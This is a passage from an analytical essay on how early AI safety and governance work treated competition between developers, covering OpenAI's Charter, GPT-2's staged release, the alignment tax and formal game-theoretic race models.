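OpenAI's promise is a real concession on paper, since few companies promise to help a rival win, but it is narrow. The Charter does not assign anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough. The promise excludes careless rivals, which are the most likely to tempt a company into hurrying. It also does not apply to competition over anything short of AGI, which includes every product sold between 2016 and 2021. OpenAI never announced in those years that a rival had met the conditions, so nobody learned what it would do if one did.

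In the Charter, OpenAI also argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society effectively, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This position is consistent with the Charter's other one, but only this one had any effect on daily work, since it gave OpenAI a reason to build the most capable systems as fast as its competitors did.

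OpenAI continued to rely on the promise for some years. In a later statement of its plans, it cited the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The promise has since lapsed. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published that April no longer include it.

### Cooperation between developers

In July 2019 three OpenAI researchers published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, the most developed account of commercial pressure in the governance literature of these years. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from the reasons companies have to make safe products: customers prefer them, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. They expect all three to work less well for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Many of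 the people it harms will be neither customers nor owners, such as a defendant kept in jail because of a biased risk score. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country.

Competition weakens these incentives further. Suppose several companies are working on similar systems and each would rather finish first than second. One of them moves money and staff from safety testing to development, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others cut their own testing to catch up. The companies may end up roughly where they started in the race, but with riskier systems. In the worst case, they cut so much that even the winner barely gains from winning. Drug companies also profit from speed, but they don't all do this. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market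 pressure have made safety failures expensive enough to stop the cuts at a level of safety most people accept.

They model the problem as a game between two companies, in which a company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and "defects" if it does not. Let a company's payoff be *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

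*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes make this more likely:

- High trust: the company becomes more confident that its rival will cooperate, so *p* rises.
- Shared upside: both gain more from developing responsibly together, so *a* rises.
- Low exposure: a company loses less by being the only careful one, so *b* rises.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by cutting corners while its rival is careful, so *c* falls.
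- Shared downside: the outcome in which both cut corners looks worse, so *d* falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2. A company should then cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If both companies come to believe that mutual carelessness is worse than they thought, and *d* falls to 1, each needs to be only more than one-half sure. But if *c* is 5, cutting corners against a careful rival is worth more than mutual care, and no amount of trust is enough to justify cooperating unless somebody changes the payoffs.

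Askell and colleagues suggest four ways of doing so. Companies and others can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. Developers can do joint research on shared problems, open more of their work to outside scrutiny, and support rewards for meeting safety standards, such as early access to the newest computing hardware, and penalties for failing to meet them. None of this requires companies to stop competing on research or products, and an agreement to stop could break antitrust law.

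Defenders of this view could cite the paper as a very strong example of social analysis that builds on engineering work. Its authors take their account of accident risk from *Concrete Problems*. They cite research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, to show how little anyone could yet tell a buyer or regulator about a system. They suggest that the simple test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 might develop into benchmarks for safety. They also include structural risks, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, alongside safety and security as part of what responsible development must address. Geoffrey Irving, a technical safety researcher, commented on drafts.

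The paper offers little evidence about real companies, as its authors mostly acknowledge. Its argument depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they concede that later entrants often do better. To study a bad case, they assume that only profit drives companies, though they do not believe this. They also admit that real cooperation comes in degrees and that a company may cut corners without realising it. The paper contains no data on how any AI developer made such a choice, and its one example of a developer acting on concerns about racing is the clause in their own employer's Charter.

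### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is better evidence that policy work could affect what engineers released. On 14 February, three days after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article appeared, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model, which had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI held back the full model out of concern about malicious uses and released a much smaller one, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

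MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI switched from withholding the model to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | a medium-sized version | about a quarter |
| August | 774 million parameters | about half |
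| 5 November | 1.5 billion parameters | all of it |

Between GPT-2 releases, OpenAI studied how people used each version and shared the full model with selected research institutions. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. By the last release, dated in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such models themselves.

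*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the process and recommended better coordination on publication. It is the clearest documented hand-off between technical and policy work in the period. Its authors include Askell and Brundage from the policy side, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who were listed first on the technical paper on GPT-2, and outside researchers such as the political scientist Sarah Kreps. People who built GPT-2 and people who studied its social effects investigated its release while it was happening, and OpenAI had said that the findings could change what it did next.

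GPT-2's delayed release was therefore a success for the division of labour, but it is weak evidence about competition. OpenAI was worried about misuse, such as automated spam and fake news, rather than pressure on developers to release too early. GPT-2 was also a research result that OpenAI was not selling, so the nine-month delay lost it some goodwill among researchers but no customers. The studies found no strong evidence of misuse, so they gave OpenAI no reason to stop the release, and the full model came out roughly when planned. It remained unknown how policy staff would fare when following their advice would cost the company money.

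Competition limited what the experiment could achieve. If others can replicate a model, one developer's restraint only delays its spread until they do. Askell and colleagues mention that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington were also experimenting with responsible publication, for a family of language models called Grover. They hoped that such experiments would reduce the risks of research collaboration between institutions. That treats the release as a step towards cooperation between developers, although at this point two groups were taking precautions separately.

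### From research to products

OpenAI was becoming a business while its policy staff were writing about races. In March 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July, the month Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's paper appeared. OpenAI said at the time that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, but that doing so would change its focus. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, which the Charter's promise did not cover, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

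Eleven months later OpenAI launched a product, an interface (API) through which paying customers could use GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. It did not publish the model itself, and in September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI argued that the revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and that it could cut off abusive users of an API but not of a published model. Both claims are plausible, but the decision is hard to interpret because keeping the model private was both the cautious choice and the profitable one.

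Defenders can point out that OpenAI kept its habits of 2019 after the change. It admitted customers gradually, reviewed their applications before they went live, and kept a waiting list until November 2021. A company interested only in sales would have moved faster, though OpenAI's stated purpose was again to prevent misuse.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, was the widest collaboration of the period and came out between the investment and the API. Its nearly 60 authors included Dafoe, researchers from CSET and the Partnership on AI, and the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. David Krueger, a co-author of ARCHES, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whose criticisms of the field appear above, were also authors, so they were helping to do the work that defenders say was under way.

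The paper by Brundage and colleagues is about verification. A company may promise to be careful, but its rivals, customers and regulators need some way to check. One of the paper's opening questions is how a developer could verify that its competitors are following good practice and not cutting corners to get ahead. This is a practical version, for engineers and auditors, of the trust problem that Askell and colleagues' game represents with the probability *p*. Brundage and colleagues propose ten mechanisms. The institutional ones include third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and a shared record of incidents. The technical ones include audit trails for AI systems, better interpretability, secure hardware and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

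A division of labour would be expected to produce work of this kind, in which social scientists identify an obstacle to cooperation and engineers work out how to remove it. But the paper made only recommendations, which no developer was obliged to adopt. It was published less than two months before the API was released.

### What passed between the two halves

Defenders of this view can therefore point to a division of labour that existed in practice. By 2019 the governance side had institutions, an agenda and staff inside at least two developers. Technical findings reached the people who studied incentives, joint teams wrote on release and verification, and one developer spread a release over nine months while it studied the consequences. Some people did work on competition in these years, even if one counts only those who worked alongside technical safety researchers.

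A critic could still question whether the work on competition changed anything. The documented effects on releases concern misuse. On competition, there are only the Charter's clause, which never took effect, and proposals for cooperation. None of these documents records a developer delaying a product because its researchers had warned about racing. Employing both kinds of researcher also did not keep a company out of the race. In 2021 Amodei, Olah and Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, were among the founders of Anthropic, so people from both sides of the division of labour left OpenAI together and started another developer.

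The defender replies that companies and governments are responsible for this failure. If executives do not follow advice about racing, that hardly shows that researchers on reward hacking should have written the advice. The field's own leader described it as in its infancy at the end of 2018, and it could not have changed an industry by 2021. Regulators had the power to raise minimum safety standards, as they had done for drugs, but had barely begun to use it.

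That reply is persuasive about blame, but the division itself still poses a problem because many decisions that matter for safety involve both fields. Uber, for example, delayed its car's emergency braking by a second to avoid false alarms. Judging that decision would have required an engineer to calculate the danger and a social scientist to ask why false alarms were so unwelcome. Dafoe suggested that the two fields could be exclusive. On that view, the case belongs to governance because it concerns the setting in which people build a system, but governance researchers cannot assess it without technical help.

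Whether competitors will cut corners on safety depends on how much money, time and performance they must give up for it, and only people who build and test systems can measure that. Dafoe knew this, so he put his request for a safety production function in a chapter on the technical field.

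## The view that technical work treated competition as a design constraint

An engineer can take competition into account without studying it. If companies drop any safety measure that puts them behind their rivals, the engineer can look for measures that add little expense and barely reduce performance. Some technical safety researchers did this by looking for methods with a low alignment tax, meaning the extra expense or lost performance of a system built to be safe, compared with one that is not. On this view, a critic who searches the technical literature for studies of competition may miss how researchers addressed it, because it appears there as a requirement that solutions have to meet.

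### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, set out the reasoning in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, an essay on what an alignment method should achieve. One of his requirements was that methods be competitive. Ideally, they would produce safe systems as efficient and capable as the best anyone could build by any means. They would need little extra data or computing power, no special engineering for each new use, and no ban on particular techniques.

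He starts by observing that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system, for example by building a spreadsheet instead. The problem is how much a developer has to give up to do so. If safe systems are less efficient, every developer must choose between efficiency and reliable control, and by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever will accept the largest risk of catastrophe. One careful developer can't fix this by using the safe method, because less careful ones will overtake it.

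Regulation might keep competition from undermining safety by requiring developers to invest in alignment or restricting the kinds of AI they deploy. Christiano thought such rules were already hard to enforce within one country and would be harder to enforce between countries, because a state that restrained its own industry would risk losing ground to a less cautious one. He still expected society to make some sacrifice for safety, but he thought a larger sacrifice would be harder to agree on, so he wanted researchers to make it as small as they could.

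He also gave an exact standard, under which a method succeeds if its extra cost is sublinear, meaning that the ratio of extra cost to basic cost approaches zero as systems become more powerful and costly. For example, if the extra cost is the square root of the basic cost, a system that costs 100 units needs another 10, or 10 per cent, while one that costs 1,000,000 units needs another 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A method that always adds 5 per cent fails the test, although it falls within the range that Dafoe's optimists expected. But the standard describes a long-run trend, so a method could pass it and still cost too much for the first companies that need it.

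Christiano admitted that his requirements were demanding and might be impossible to meet. If they were, he wanted researchers to find out exactly why, because people would need institutions to cope with whatever disadvantages were unavoidable. In a 2019 talk, which he posted as *AI alignment landscape*, he showed a diagram that included policy work alongside technical work to reduce the tax. According to a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, strategy and policy work would improve people's ability to pay the tax and to handle AI's effects.

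### Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals

A research agenda written mostly at DeepMind included a similar requirement. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training one model to learn what a user wants from the user's feedback, then training an agent to satisfy that model. They wanted the method to be "economical", with no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents, in order "to defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents". The method saves money partly because the user does not have to give feedback on everything the agent does.

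David Krueger, the second author, worked on this agenda as an intern at DeepMind and later wrote ARCHES with Critch. The agenda deals with one agent and one user, the case that ARCHES calls single/single delegation. Researchers could therefore treat competition as a constraint without studying more than one developer.

At MIRI, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the requirement into part of a systematic comparison. Two of his four criteria concern alignment. Outer alignment asks whether people would like a model that really pursued the objective they trained it on, and inner alignment asks whether training will produce such a model. The other two criteria divide up competitiveness, which he found "a bit of a murky concept":

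- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead, or a group of such teams, afford to use the method without completely throwing that lead away?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the things people want advanced AI for, such as filling particular economic roles?

The training test is looser than Christiano's standard. A team that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on safety, so a method may pass the test when the careful team has a long lead but fail when the race is close. Hubinger thought researchers could easily focus on alignment and forget competitiveness, or the reverse. He argued that a proposal to do nothing is safe in itself but leaves the world no better off.

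One of his proposals, microscope AI, shows how the criteria work. Developers train a model to predict data and never let it act in the world. They use transparency tools, which reveal what happens inside a model, to check that it is only predicting and not searching for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the tools to find out what the model has learned, and people use that knowledge to make better decisions.

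Hubinger was unsure whether microscope AI would be aligned, partly because nobody knew whether predicting could be cleanly separated from pursuing a goal. On training competitiveness, he thought the first step, training a powerful predictor, looked promising given the success of models such as GPT-2. The resources needed to extract the predictor's knowledge were unknown and depended on how good transparency tools became.

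Performance competitiveness was perhaps the biggest doubt about microscope AI. It is unlikely to help with tasks that need fine motor control, and it is no use for minor decisions so numerous that a company could not afford to pay people to make them. But if people mainly want advanced AI for a few large decisions, such as those a chief executive makes, keeping a person in charge costs little, and giving that person better knowledge may be enough. Some customers might pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker. Whether microscope AI is competitive therefore depends on what the market will want, and Hubinger gave no figures for this.

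His assessment of another proposal, STEM AI, suggests that a commercially valuable system could make the competitive setting worse. STEM AI would work only on science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would try to keep it from thinking about people. It might find cures for major illnesses and bring huge economic gains. But it could not help with alignment research, which involves thinking about people, and its discoveries might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it easier to align.

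Hubinger listed global coordination to avoid building advanced AI as a possible answer to the wider problem, but he limited his paper from the start to proposals for building it.

### Cooperation as a technical subject

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) went further and made interaction a subject for technical research. Dafoe, a leading scholar of AI governance, was now proposing work for machine learning researchers, and his seven co-authors all had posts at DeepMind. The paper defines Cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It calls alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine that should serve that person, and its own subject "horizontal" because it involves several parties whose preferences all count.

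The agenda is organised around four things that cooperation may require: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making binding commitments, and having institutions such as norms or laws. Dafoe and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show why commitment matters. Two players each score 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Each player scores half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so better information and more talk do not help. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does, the other player must choose between 1 and 0, and so cooperates.

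Askell and colleagues' game includes a situation in which no amount of trust is enough to get two AI developers to cooperate by finishing their safety tests. Binding promises would help in that situation. Dafoe and colleagues thought technical research could help make promises binding through software-enforced contracts, trusted hardware and tamper-proof records. They also discuss cryptographic methods that let the owner of some information permit one narrow use of it and keep the rest private. Developers might use these methods to prove to each other that they had run their tests without revealing their models, though the agenda's own examples are medical research and tracing infections.

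Dafoe and colleagues made a rough count of citations to compare how much attention different fields gave to cooperation. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations to work on situations with several agents were to work on pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The figure was 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other research on multiple agents. The count relied on keywords and covered the games that researchers study, not the conduct of AI companies. It is some evidence that machine learning under-weighted cooperation in general, but little evidence about races between developers.

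The proposals are also general, and their two extended examples are self-driving cars sharing a road and governments preparing for pandemics. Dafoe and colleagues take the parties' basic preferences as given, so a developer that wanted above all to be first would still want that. The new tools would help only if it and its rivals had some shared interest in a safer race. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation can harm outsiders, for example when companies collude on prices. An agreement between developers to slow down could face the same objection.

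### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is a revised and expanded successor to the 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems*. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also co-wrote the earlier paper. In the introduction to the June 2022 revision, Hendrycks and his co-authors treat competitive pressure as a source of hazards, alongside a late start on safety research and the unfamiliar complexity of machine learning systems.

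Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which they say made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, took shortcuts on safety and pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The researchers do not expect regulation to prevent such cases reliably, because governments usually write strong safety rules only after a catastrophe, and lobbying or fear of foreign competitors can obstruct such rules.

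They argue, much as Christiano does, that early safety research could reduce the cost of building safe systems, and so reduce the pressure on companies to take shortcuts. They add that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards if researchers already have solutions to offer. Technical work can therefore change the terms of competition, because regulators can only require tests that have already been invented.

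The research problems themselves do less to address competition. The most relevant part, systemic safety, covers the wider setting in which people use machine learning. Its two topics are machine learning for cybersecurity, such as software that detects intruders or repairs insecure code, and machine learning for better decision-making, with tools that forecast events and alert leaders to things they have missed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons were dependable, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War brought the world close to catastrophe. A good forecasting tool might help in a crisis between states, but it would have given Boeing's managers little reason to delay an aircraft.

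Hendrycks and colleagues call policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment", and cite Dafoe's agenda and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They focus on machine learning experiments because they expect most readers to be technical researchers. They also suggest that auditing tools for regulators, or machine learning that helps people cooperate, could become part of systemic safety. Their paper is more useful than *Concrete Problems* for researchers who want to work on competition, but it does not pose a research problem about races between developers.

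### What a lower tax changes

A cheaper safety method can change the incentives in a race. This partly answers the objection that designing for a race takes the incentives as given, when it might be better to slow the race or change its rules. In the earlier example of Askell and colleagues' game, a company had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would cooperate. If cheaper safety raised the payoff for a company that is careful alone from 0 to 1, the company would need to be only more than one-half sure. Cheaper safety should also reduce the gain from cutting corners, which would lower the threshold further.

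A lower alignment tax leaves much else about the race unchanged, including the size of the prize and the number of competitors. The competitiveness criteria also favour measures that one developer can adopt without falling behind. A rule that made every developer wait six months would delay them all considerably, but need not make any of them lose its place. Such a rule does badly if one counts only the burden on each developer, even though it might do more for safety than a less burdensome method would.

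The tax also has to include the work of checking that a method succeeded, which remains even if the method doesn't reduce performance. Competition may push a company to skip these tests or release a system early. Hubinger partly allows for this, since a method can fail his training test if the model has great difficulty passing the safety checks that go with it. But some checks take a long time even if they are cheap. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety solutions must stand the test of time, and give the example of a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem that passed peer review and went unchallenged for years. A company three months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead if it waited years for someone to find such a flaw.

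The Uber case suggests that companies may not accept even a modest tax. Before the crash, Uber had not fixed the radar conflict with Volvo's brakes and had not kept a second operator in each car. Neither precaution would have made its driving software worse, so a researcher who measured the tax only as lost performance would have found none to reduce.

### How far the criterion spread

Christiano wrote that requirements like his were "rarely explicitly considered in the current AI community". The agendas from DeepMind and MIRI show that others used them too, but these researchers were closely connected. Hubinger thanked Christiano for comments, and several of the 11 proposals build on Christiano's ideas. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses Hubinger's two-part test under slightly different names, and cites Christiano for the alignment tax. Hendrycks and colleagues used the cost of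 safety to explain why research was worth doing, but did not use it to rate their research problems.

This evidence refutes the claim that technical researchers never considered competition. It also counts against the idea that anyone who adopted the accident lens stopped thinking about incentives, since Christiano co-wrote the paper that popularised that lens. It answers less well the charge that researchers gave competition too little weight, because a few agendas do not show that ordinary safety papers had to meet the criterion.

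By 2025 and 2026 the tax was a common subject in machine learning, often under the name "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on it to a 2021 paper by Askell and others, and lists several attempts to reduce it. One freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning during safety training. Some of this work keeps the original argument about adoption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is easy to implement and reduces capability only slightly. It reports only a marginal loss of capability from its own method, which adds synthetic data to a model's training.

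Other papers define the tax purely by test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, and counts no tax if the score stays the same or rises. These definitions make the tax easy to measure, but they don't require the model to reach a particular level of safety, so a method could have a low tax because it did very little to make the model safer.

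Researchers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss of general performance. The survey describes how Huang and others trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with a larger loss of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

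The newer work covers fairly recent models, though not necessarily the most advanced. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines the drawbacks of safety behaviour across languages in models from the Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, comparing each model with a version whose safety behaviour the researchers had largely removed. Outsiders can make this comparison only when developers release the weights, as they did for these models.

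*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closest to Christiano's standard. It measures lost capability at a fixed level of safety, so a method can't appear to sacrifice little capability just because it provides little safety. It also examines how much data, computing power or other resources a method needs as models become more capable. Researchers could use such measurements to check whether the share of resources going to safety shrinks. They would still have to add the time a developer spends on testing before release, which a drop in a model's test scores does not measure.

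## Were the dangers of racing already understood? The formal race models

Christiano and the researchers who followed him argued informally that racing makes developers careless, but other researchers had already expressed the argument mathematically. In a race model, competing developers give up some safety for a better chance of finishing first, and the modeller calculates how much they give up. The model that most later ones build on is older than *Concrete Problems*, so it counts against the claim that nobody worked on incentives. It is less clear whether anyone building AI systems could have used it.

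Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out that model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for FHI. *AI & Society* published it in 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems*. Armstrong and Bostrom had also worked on keeping AI systems themselves safe, having already written with Anders Sandberg about how to control an AI that only answers questions.

### How the 2013 model works

Suppose *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

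A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival's working AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions when μ is high.

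Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

In the no-information case, teams do not know even their own capability. The researchers thought this close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Against this, its own AI is now more likely to fail if it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

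*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

This holds while μ is below *en*. At higher values every team takes full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. The most capable team always wins, so a team wins with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that every rival is weaker. The same comparison of gain and cost gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so weak teams take the largest risks.

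In the public-information case, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to choose a safety level of *s* − Δ or lower. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*.

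Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the risk of disaster:

- Private information: 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*. At higher values, add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk with no information is zero, because *s* = 2/2 = 1. With private information, the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or one-third. With public information, it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five-twelfths. The table also includes a case with half the enmity and a case with more teams, both with μ = 2.

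| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The zeros are sensitive to the value of μ. In the first row, μ is just high enough for teams to take full precautions. If it falls to 1, the three risks become 50, 67 and 67 per cent.

### Why knowing more makes the race worse

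As one would expect, less enmity, fewer teams and a greater role for skill all tend to make the race safer. More surprisingly, information about the teams' strength makes it more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its own strength has an average chance of winning, which it would put at risk by cutting corners, while a team that knows it is weak has less to lose because it will seldom win anyway. When everyone's strength is public, a leader with a close rival has to drop its precautions to stay ahead.

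With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. As μ rises, the probability of that falls quickly, in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, the danger arises when the top two teams are close, and the probability of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

This also lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff before capabilities are drawn. For two teams with an enmity of 1, it is half the expected safety level. In the first row of the table, that is 0.50 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information, so both teams would choose to have no information if they could.

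Armstrong and colleagues found two exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78 per cent with private information, 67 per cent with public information and 50 per cent with none. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when information is private and μ is high, because with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

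Based on these results, they suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. In some conditions they would encourage teams to keep their capabilities secret, though they add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. They call the model simple and list refinements such as uncertain information about rivals and a race that unfolds over time.

### Successors up to 2021

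Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked who would enter such a race. In their model, every team pays for its research, whether or not it wins. A team that invests *x* against a rival's *y* wins with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance its technology could give it and *b* is the difficulty of the research. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

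If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs *k*, a team with no rival can afford to invest up to *a*/*k* − *b* units. The team that can afford the most drives the others out. For example, if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1 for both teams, a team that pays 0.20 per unit can afford 3 units, while a team that pays 0.25 can afford only 2.2. Once the first team has invested 3 units, the second should expect to lose money on any investment it makes.

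Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious competitors was unlikely to be large. This is reassuring if extra teams add risk, as they usually do in the 2013 model. However, a leader that wants profit more than victory invests less and may leave room for a weaker rival. Naudé and Dimitri recommended that governments buy AI research and tax a finished system more heavily the less friendly it is. The teams in their model choose how much to spend but not how careful to be, so the model is about who races, and we can learn little from it about how racing affects safety. The tax would require an official who could measure friendliness.

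Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, split the race into many rounds. In each round, a careful developer moves at speed 1, and its precautions reduce its payoff. A careless developer avoids that reduction and moves at a higher speed *v*, but has probability *p* of losing its winnings to a setback. Each developer in a population of 100 is always careful, is never careful, or starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move. Developers imitate those who do better.

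In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the income from each round. If all developers are careless, they finish *v* times as fast but lose their winnings with probability *p*. Care is therefore better for everyone when (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, that is, when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so imitation favours carelessness until *p* passes 1 − 1/(3*v*). If carelessness makes development 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

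Han and colleagues want regulation when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, because developers would all be better off careful but become careless anyway. Above 78 per cent, fear of a setback keeps developers careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do harm, because speed is worth more than the setbacks it causes. In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers generally do better. Even then, the researchers would encourage more risk under some conditions.

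The argument against regulating low risks depends on how Han and colleagues measure welfare, which is by the average payoff of the developers. They report that their results hold when the racers share a setback, but harm to people outside the race would be a reason to regulate at lower values of *p*. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) examines how the pattern of contacts among developers affects the same game. Han and his co-authors worked in university computing departments and AI laboratories, so technical researchers were studying the subject, although not the groups usually counted as technical AI safety.

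*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, takes up some of the questions about leads and laggards that Dafoe had asked in his 2018 agenda. It only just falls within the period. The draft with that title dates from 2022, but the bibliography of a later race model lists a 2021 working paper by the same three authors, *International Strategic Dynamics of Technology Races With Safety-Performance Tradeoffs*.

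In this model, states can deploy a technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it deploys the technology despite the risk. In that situation, the shared risk falls once the trailing state catches up, so a tied race can be safer than one with a narrow lead. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position.

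*Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the case for technical safety work. When states are holding back their most dangerous designs, making those designs somewhat safer may tempt a state to deploy them. This effect, known as risk compensation, can cancel the benefit of the improvement or even leave the world worse off.

### Whether later work overturned the first results

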